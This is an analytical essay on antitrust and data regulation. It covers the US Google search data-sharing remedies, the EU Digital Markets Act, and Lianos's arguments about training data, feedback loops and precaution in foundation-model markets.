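The American order comes from the antitrust case in which Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had maintained monopolies in general search and search text ads (MediaPost, *Judge Won't Immediately Pause Google Antitrust Order*). In September 2025 he decided that Google must give "qualified competitors" certain data from its search index and on how users interact with results, but no ads data (Fortune, 2025). The resulting order was issued in December 2025 (Knight-Georgetown Institute, *Designing the Technical Committee*, 2026). The remedies last six years.

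According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, Mehta regarded the scale Google gained by illegally maintaining its monopoly as one of the "fruits" of the violation, and data sharing as a reasonable way to address it. This differs from Lianos's account of the data feedback loop, because a court can order Google to share data it gained through illegal conduct without finding that data made Google dominant in the first place.

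A committee of technical experts will help apply the order by hearing complaints and advising on how often Google must disclose user data, on the licences, and on which competitors qualify, according to a court filing published by the US Department of Justice (2026). According to a commentary in Tech Policy Press, applying the remedies will take a great deal of work, so the committee needs enough staff and resources. Google has used its discretion to undermine similar remedies in Europe, according to the same commentary.

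Both sides have appealed. In May 2026 Mehta refused to pause the sharing during the appeals, but left Google free to ask again. He wrote that sharing was still months away, so nobody yet had a "concrete point of reference" for the harm it might do (MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026)). The government wants the appeals court to stop Google from paying Apple and others a share of search ad revenue, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Google wants the whole verdict overturned and argues that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026)). Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026.

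In Europe, Google's duty to share data has applied since 7 March 2024, but the Commission spent two years in talks before it opened proceedings to specify the details. The European Commission (2026) notes that such proceedings do not lead to fines. Google had until November 2026 to finalise the dataset and has until January 2027 to set a price for it. Google appealed in September. The best evidence on whether shared data would help a new search engine still comes from experiments and models.

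Other parts of the Act resemble Economides and Lianos's remaining proposals. Article 6(9) lets users move their data out of a gatekeeper's service continuously and in real time. Article 6(10) gives businesses access to data generated by their own customers on the platform, but to personal data only if those customers consent. Article 7 requires the largest messaging services to work with smaller ones, but does not cover social networks. Under Article 6(7), Google must also open 11 Android features to other companies' AI services, according to the interoperability part of the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*.

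The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, covers more companies than the gatekeepers. It gives people and businesses access to data they generate with connected products such as cars and machines, makes it easier to switch cloud providers, and protects smaller firms from unfair contract terms on data. Lianos and colleagues observe that the Act indirectly recognises something close to a property right for the companies that collect the data. That could work against its purpose, because a user who has to claim access is in a weaker position than the company that already holds the data.

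### Public rules, private rules and Lianos's part in legislation

The search orders combine public and private rules, as Lianos and colleagues recommend. They argue that a central firm that sets its own rules can keep too much of the value others help create and has little reason to prevent harm to outsiders. Public rules can correct this, but may become outdated or produce compliance only on paper. Google's first dataset, which lacked nearly every unique query, looks like an example of paper compliance. The Commission's answer is to set the terms of private contracts by public decision and have independent auditors check them.

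Lianos and colleagues compare nine arrangements, ranging from a central firm that gives its participants a say to publicly controlled infrastructure, such as India's digital identity and payment systems. They want authorities to compare the flaws of each option instead of assuming that regulation will work wherever a market fails, or vice versa. The EU's Digital Markets Act, for example, sets fixed duties for gatekeepers, while Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act allows rules tailored to each firm and exempts conduct whose benefits to users outweigh the harm to competition.

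The comparison lists the options without ranking them, and Lianos and colleagues acknowledge that applying it to specific problems needs more research. They would also let authorities use the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty about a serious threat is not enough reason to do nothing. The principle doesn't settle the dispute over search data, because one side fears a permanent monopoly and the other fears that people's searches will be exposed.

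Lianos also negotiated the Digital Markets Act for Greece and sat on the EU's High Level Group for the Act, according to his EUI profile. Two Commission departments had put forward the proposal, so his documented role was to negotiate and advise on it, not to write it.

Lianos had a more direct role in Greek law, chairing the commission that prepared the bill behind a major competition reform in January 2022. In July 2021, when the bill was still a draft that had not reached parliament, he told Competition Policy International that it contained a new provision on "abuse of ecosystem power". The provision was meant to fill the gap he sees in competition law, under which dominance is assessed one market at a time. He wanted EU countries to experiment with such rules alongside the Digital Markets Act, and compared the Greek proposal to a German provision that addresses the same gap.

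## Control of training data and the market for foundation models

Europe's rules on search data and digital ecosystems came after a few companies had won those markets. In *Synthetic futures and competition law* (2025), Lianos argues that authorities should act earlier on artificial intelligence, before they can be sure that any company will dominate it. His argument concerns foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. In *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, Stucke and Ezrachi contrast them with a bank's narrow model that can only predict which borrowers will default. A developer first trains a foundation model on huge amounts of text, images or other material, then refines it with smaller sets of examples and people's ratings of its answers.

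Lianos spends much of his article reporting what authorities fear. The US Federal Trade Commission and Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) worry that a few firms will control the data, computing power and skilled staff that developers need. Lianos takes these worries seriously but objects that the authorities mostly apply conventional economic models of how firms shut out rivals, with little adjustment for how AI works. He doesn't offer a replacement model or new measurements. His own claims are about user feedback and manipulation and, above all, how to act under uncertainty.

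### How training data could entrench a few firms

Large platforms already hold data that a new developer lacks. Google has people's searches and YouTube's videos, and Meta has trained its models on public Facebook and Instagram posts. But Abbott and Marar argue in *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, a paper from the free-market Mercatus Center, that anyone can scrape (automatically copy) public posts. Radsch (2026) gives reasons to doubt this in *Layered Data, Layered Power*. Google has told other companies that training on YouTube videos breaks its terms of service, and X gave its users' posts to Elon Musk's xAI while restricting outsiders' access, so developers are not always allowed to use material that the public can see.

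Developers can also buy data. According to Radsch, Reddit made $60 million deals to supply OpenAI and Google with its users' posts, and after the Google deal it blocked other search engines. Such a licence could deny rivals material they can't find elsewhere. But Radsch's review found that exclusive deals with AI developers are extremely rare, and she thinks licensed data is unlikely to be decisive while they remain so. She is more concerned about terms that could have a similar effect, such as payment in credits for one company's cloud services, which give a publisher a reason to stay with that company.

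Licences matter more if free data runs out. Lianos notes that early models such as Llama 2 and Stable Diffusion relied only on publicly accessible data, and that this approach may soon reach its limits. He quotes the CMA's warning that developers could use up the free data or find that it grows more slowly. Websites are also restricting access, and Cloudflare, which routes about a fifth of the world's web traffic, now blocks AI crawlers by default. Developers that scraped those sites earlier still have their copies, while newcomers must pay for the data or do without it. Radsch argues that publishers find it especially hard to refuse Google because keeping their pages out of its AI products could make them less visible in search.

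Synthetic data, which AI systems generate, might fill the gap. Lianos argues that it is not a cheap substitute for real data, because models can collapse when developers train them on the output of earlier models. Over several generations, rare cases disappear first and the results become increasingly alike. But this shows only that it is dangerous to keep training models on the output of earlier ones. Developers can mix synthetic data with real data, and Abbott and Marar cite an experiment in which a model trained on synthetic images performed better than one trained on real images.

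However, those images came from another model that had learned from real pictures. Radsch therefore expects developers that already have good models and real data to benefit most from synthetic data. She makes an exception for data from rule-based settings such as mathematics and physics simulations. For example, a program can generate and solve equations without user data.

Radsch argues more broadly that these sources reinforce one another, which she calls layered data power. Google can use searches to improve a model, put the model into its search engine, and learn from how people respond. It also influences the terms on which publishers supply new material. An authority that examines search alone will miss most of this, as Lianos says of ecosystems generally. Radsch therefore criticises the remedies in the American search case, which give rivals some data but leave Google free to use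 its own for AI. Her framework explains how small advantages could add up, but does not measure how much each contributes.

### European rules on AI training

The Digital Markets Act's consent rule for combining personal data may also cover AI training. In October 2025, the European Commission and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) published draft guidelines on how the Act fits with data protection law. The University of Exeter's *Digital markets and data protection guidelines "silence" on AI training* reports that researchers at Exeter, Düsseldorf and Leiden have criticised the draft for having no policy on AI training, which they say could let platforms combine huge datasets to train models while their rivals have nothing equivalent.

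According to Digital Watch's *Public consultation*, by contrast, the draft requires platforms to get specific and separate consent to combine data, including for AI training, and does not let them rely on "legitimate interest" instead. That legal ground lets a company use data without consent if its reasons outweigh people's rights. The law firm Taylor Wessing also lists AI training among the issues the draft affects.

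The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. The researchers want the guidelines to state that combining data to train foundation models requires consent. If the general rule already covers training, that statement would make the rule easier to enforce without changing it. They go further in also asking that rivals get data for AI development, with privacy safeguards. The Commission's order on Google's search data, by contrast, forbids recipients to train general-purpose models on that data.

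The EDPB's separate draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) would let private developers rely on legitimate interest to scrape the web if they meet certain conditions. If Digital Watch is right about the other draft, a platform would need consent to pool its own users' data but a start-up would not need it to scrape the web, which would favour newcomers. However, the EDPB also suggests leaving out websites that clearly object to scraping, which may disadvantage newcomers more than developers that copied those sites years ago.

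Enforcement is still at an early stage. In December 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises several global technology companies for the EU, disclosed that it had been discussing AI agents and model training with them.

### Does feedback from users shut out rivals?

Lianos claims that feedback loops in AI exclude rivals more strongly than older data feedback loops do, and so give the first successful firm a large advantage. He also quotes the CMA as saying that a model's performance is "essentially fixed" once its developer has finished training it, and that extra users have no immediate direct effect on that performance. This seems to contradict his claim.

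If someone corrects a chatbot's mistake about a tax rule, the next person to ask will get an answer from the same model, unchanged by the correction. But the developer can use the correction to train the next version. Feedback can therefore still work with a delay, so the CMA's remark doesn't refute Lianos. It does make his comparison harder to defend, because a search engine can use people's clicks to change its results without training a new model. Lianos doesn't show how much of each new version's improvement comes from users rather than from better methods, more computing power or paid experts, as he would need to do to defend the comparison.

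Radsch thinks dominance is more likely when a service learns about each user separately as well as from its users as a group. An assistant that remembers someone's projects and preferences immediately becomes more useful to that person, even if the underlying model never changes. Anyone who switches to a rival has to start again, unless they can take what the assistant has stored about them. This seems a more plausible way for AI companies to lock in users than a general improvement that reaches everyone months later.

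### The case that data is not a barrier

The best evidence against Lianos is the success of companies that started without a platform's data. Manne and Auer (2024), in *From Data Myths to Data Reality*, point out that OpenAI, then little known, produced a popular chatbot before Google and Meta did, although Meta had arguably the world's largest collection of real chats. They conclude that a developer needs enough data, not the most data, and that engineering matters more. They also warn that holding back the older platforms could protect OpenAI from its strongest competitors.

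Abbott and Marar add that having the right data often matters more than having more data. A facial recognition system for a large American city will work better if it learns from 100,000 varied faces than from a million faces of one sex or race. They also note that data owners can sell the same data to many developers and have good reason to do so.

Part of this dispute is over what "barrier to entry" means. Abbott and Marar call a cost a barrier only if it leaves consumers worse off than the measures meant to remove it would. By that definition, a start-up that fails because it can't afford data hasn't faced a barrier if forcing others to share would do more harm. Lianos and the authorities use the term more loosely. It is more useful to ask whether new developers have managed to build leading models.

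Many developers have come close to the leading models. By November 2024, 17 laboratories had produced models that outperformed the original GPT-4, according to Abbott and Marar, though GPT-4 was by then 20 months old. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek roughly matched leading models at much lower cost, and published its model for others to use. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are still Chinese and trail the leaders by some months. In November 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked models from Anthropic and OpenAI, neither of which began with a search engine or a social network, above Google's newest release. But a Google model with restricted access had led the same ranking in late October.

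Usage is much more concentrated. Abbott and Marar report that in December 2025 ChatGPT had 61.3% of the chatbot market, Google's Gemini had 14.6%, and Microsoft's Copilot, which also runs on OpenAI's models, had 12.6%. Everyone else, including Anthropic, shared the remaining 11.5%. If feedback from chatbot users were decisive, Anthropic should have struggled to keep up with OpenAI, and it hasn't. The comparison isn't perfect, because these shares may miss people who use Anthropic's models through other software, but it still counts against the strong version of Lianos's claim.

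Computing power looks like a tighter constraint than data. OpenAI and Anthropic managed without a platform's user data, but they needed money and computing power from platforms. Microsoft invested nearly $14 billion in OpenAI, and Amazon gave Anthropic billions of dollars and access to its chips and cloud. Lianos notes that developers who cannot afford their own data centres depend on three large cloud companies and a few specialists, and that Nvidia dominates the supply of chips. DeepSeek's savings show that good engineering can ease this constraint.

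Abbott and Marar see the partnerships as a sign of healthy competition because they help start-ups challenge larger firms. The authorities Lianos cites fear that the same deals will let cloud companies restrict rivals' access to models. They also warn that a developer could close an open model once customers depend on it.

### Personalised prices and manipulation

Lianos discusses the concern that AI will make personalised pricing more exact. Even fierce competition between AI developers would not stop a shop from using AI to charge each customer as much as they will pay. Suppose a product costs 2 to make, and one customer would pay up to 10 for it and another up to 4. At a competitive price of 2, the first would gain 8 and the second 2. A seller who knew what each would pay could charge them 10 and 4 and keep the whole gain.

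A monopolist who had to charge everyone the same price would earn most by charging 10, and the second customer would not buy. Compared with that, personalised prices would add a sale and leave the first customer no worse off, which is why Lianos accepts that the overall effect is ambiguous. He also reports a concern that people may shop around less and end up with less suitable products and higher prices.

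A company can use the same kind of knowledge against a rival. Lianos gives the example of Uber, which identified drivers who also worked for Lyft and offered them targeted benefits to work only for Uber.

Lianos criticises the authorities for overlooking what happens when AI spreads through many parts of life at once. Powerful companies might then know people's desires well enough to manipulate them on a large scale. This extends his earlier work on exploitation, in which manipulation is one way a dominant firm can harm its users. He does not estimate how likely or serious such manipulation would be.

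### Acting under uncertainty

This lack of numbers is central to Lianos's case for precaution. He distinguishes risk, where the possible outcomes and their chances are known, from uncertainty, where the outcomes are known but there is no basis for assigning chances. Under ignorance, even the outcomes are unknown. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis works best for risk. If a measure costs 1 and would prevent a permanent monopoly that costs society 100, it is worth taking when the chance of that monopoly is above 1%. An authority that can't tell whether the chance is 0.1% or 10% can't use this calculation to decide.

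Lianos thinks AI markets are often hard to predict because they are complex systems. Feedback can turn a small change into a sudden and perhaps irreversible one, and an analysis focused on average outcomes will underestimate rare disasters. Authorities have written that it is "impossible to accurately assess" how new AI products will affect competition.

Lianos therefore recommends the precautionary principle, which would let authorities act against a serious threat before they are certain of it. They could give more weight to evidence of grave, irreversible harm than to evidence of no harm. They would then raise more false alarms but miss fewer real problems. They could also presume that certain conduct is harmful unless the company shows otherwise. Lianos does not apply this to data licences, but an authority might presume that a leading AI developer's exclusive deal with a large online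 forum harms competition.

For early warning, authorities can also scan for new threats and ask expert panels for forecasts, and companies can test their own systems for effects on competition. Supervised trials would let both learn before a product spreads. Lianos also wants remedies introduced in steps, so that authorities can adjust them as they learn.

The US Clayton Act of 1914 already aimed to stop monopolies "in their incipiency", and the Supreme Court later held that Congress had been concerned "with probabilities, not certainties". Europe has shown similar caution about data. Manne and Auer describe how the European Commission let Google buy Fitbit, which makes fitness trackers, only if Google kept Fitbit's data out of its advertising business. They think there is little evidence for such fears. Stucke and Ezrachi defend early action because it is much easier to keep a market open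 than to reopen it. Many competition officials have told them that their agencies missed or underestimated the forces that produced today's dominant platforms.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that a strong precautionary principle would demand action "even if the supporting evidence is speculative" and the costs are high. Lianos quotes his conclusion that this leads to paralysis. Regulation also carries risks, so the principle can forbid a regulation as well as the activity it targets. For instance, a ban on new data deals might protect companies that already have plenty of data.

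Lianos replies that authorities should count the benefits they give up as one of the harms of regulating. That is sensible, but it brings back much of the cost-benefit analysis he wanted to replace. He also wants measures to be proportionate to how plausible and severe a threat is, and judging plausibility requires at least a rough guess at probability. His approach is most convincing for cheap, reversible measures and least convincing where he would allow a ban on a technology because its possible harms, which nobody can yet describe, might be impossible to contain.

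Critics such as Abbott and Marar also say that precaution slows innovation. They prefer "permissionless innovation", which lets companies experiment until someone identifies a clear harm. They argue that even a slight drop in the rate of technological progress causes large losses over time. They cite studies that found fewer new firms and less venture capital after the EU's data protection law took effect, while Google and Meta found it easier than smaller firms to get users' consent. Lianos answers that precaution can protect innovation by keeping several technological paths open, and that society should care about the direction of innovation as well as the amount.

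The European experience is a good reason to avoid expensive rules that only large companies can easily follow. It is a weaker reason to avoid a narrow rule against exclusive data licences, because such a rule would cost a small developer little and might give it access to more data. Abbott and Marar think a dominant AI company can already be punished under American law for buying exclusive rights to a dataset to shut out rivals. But they would make the authority prove harm case by case, whereas Lianos would sometimes make the company prove that its conduct is harmless.
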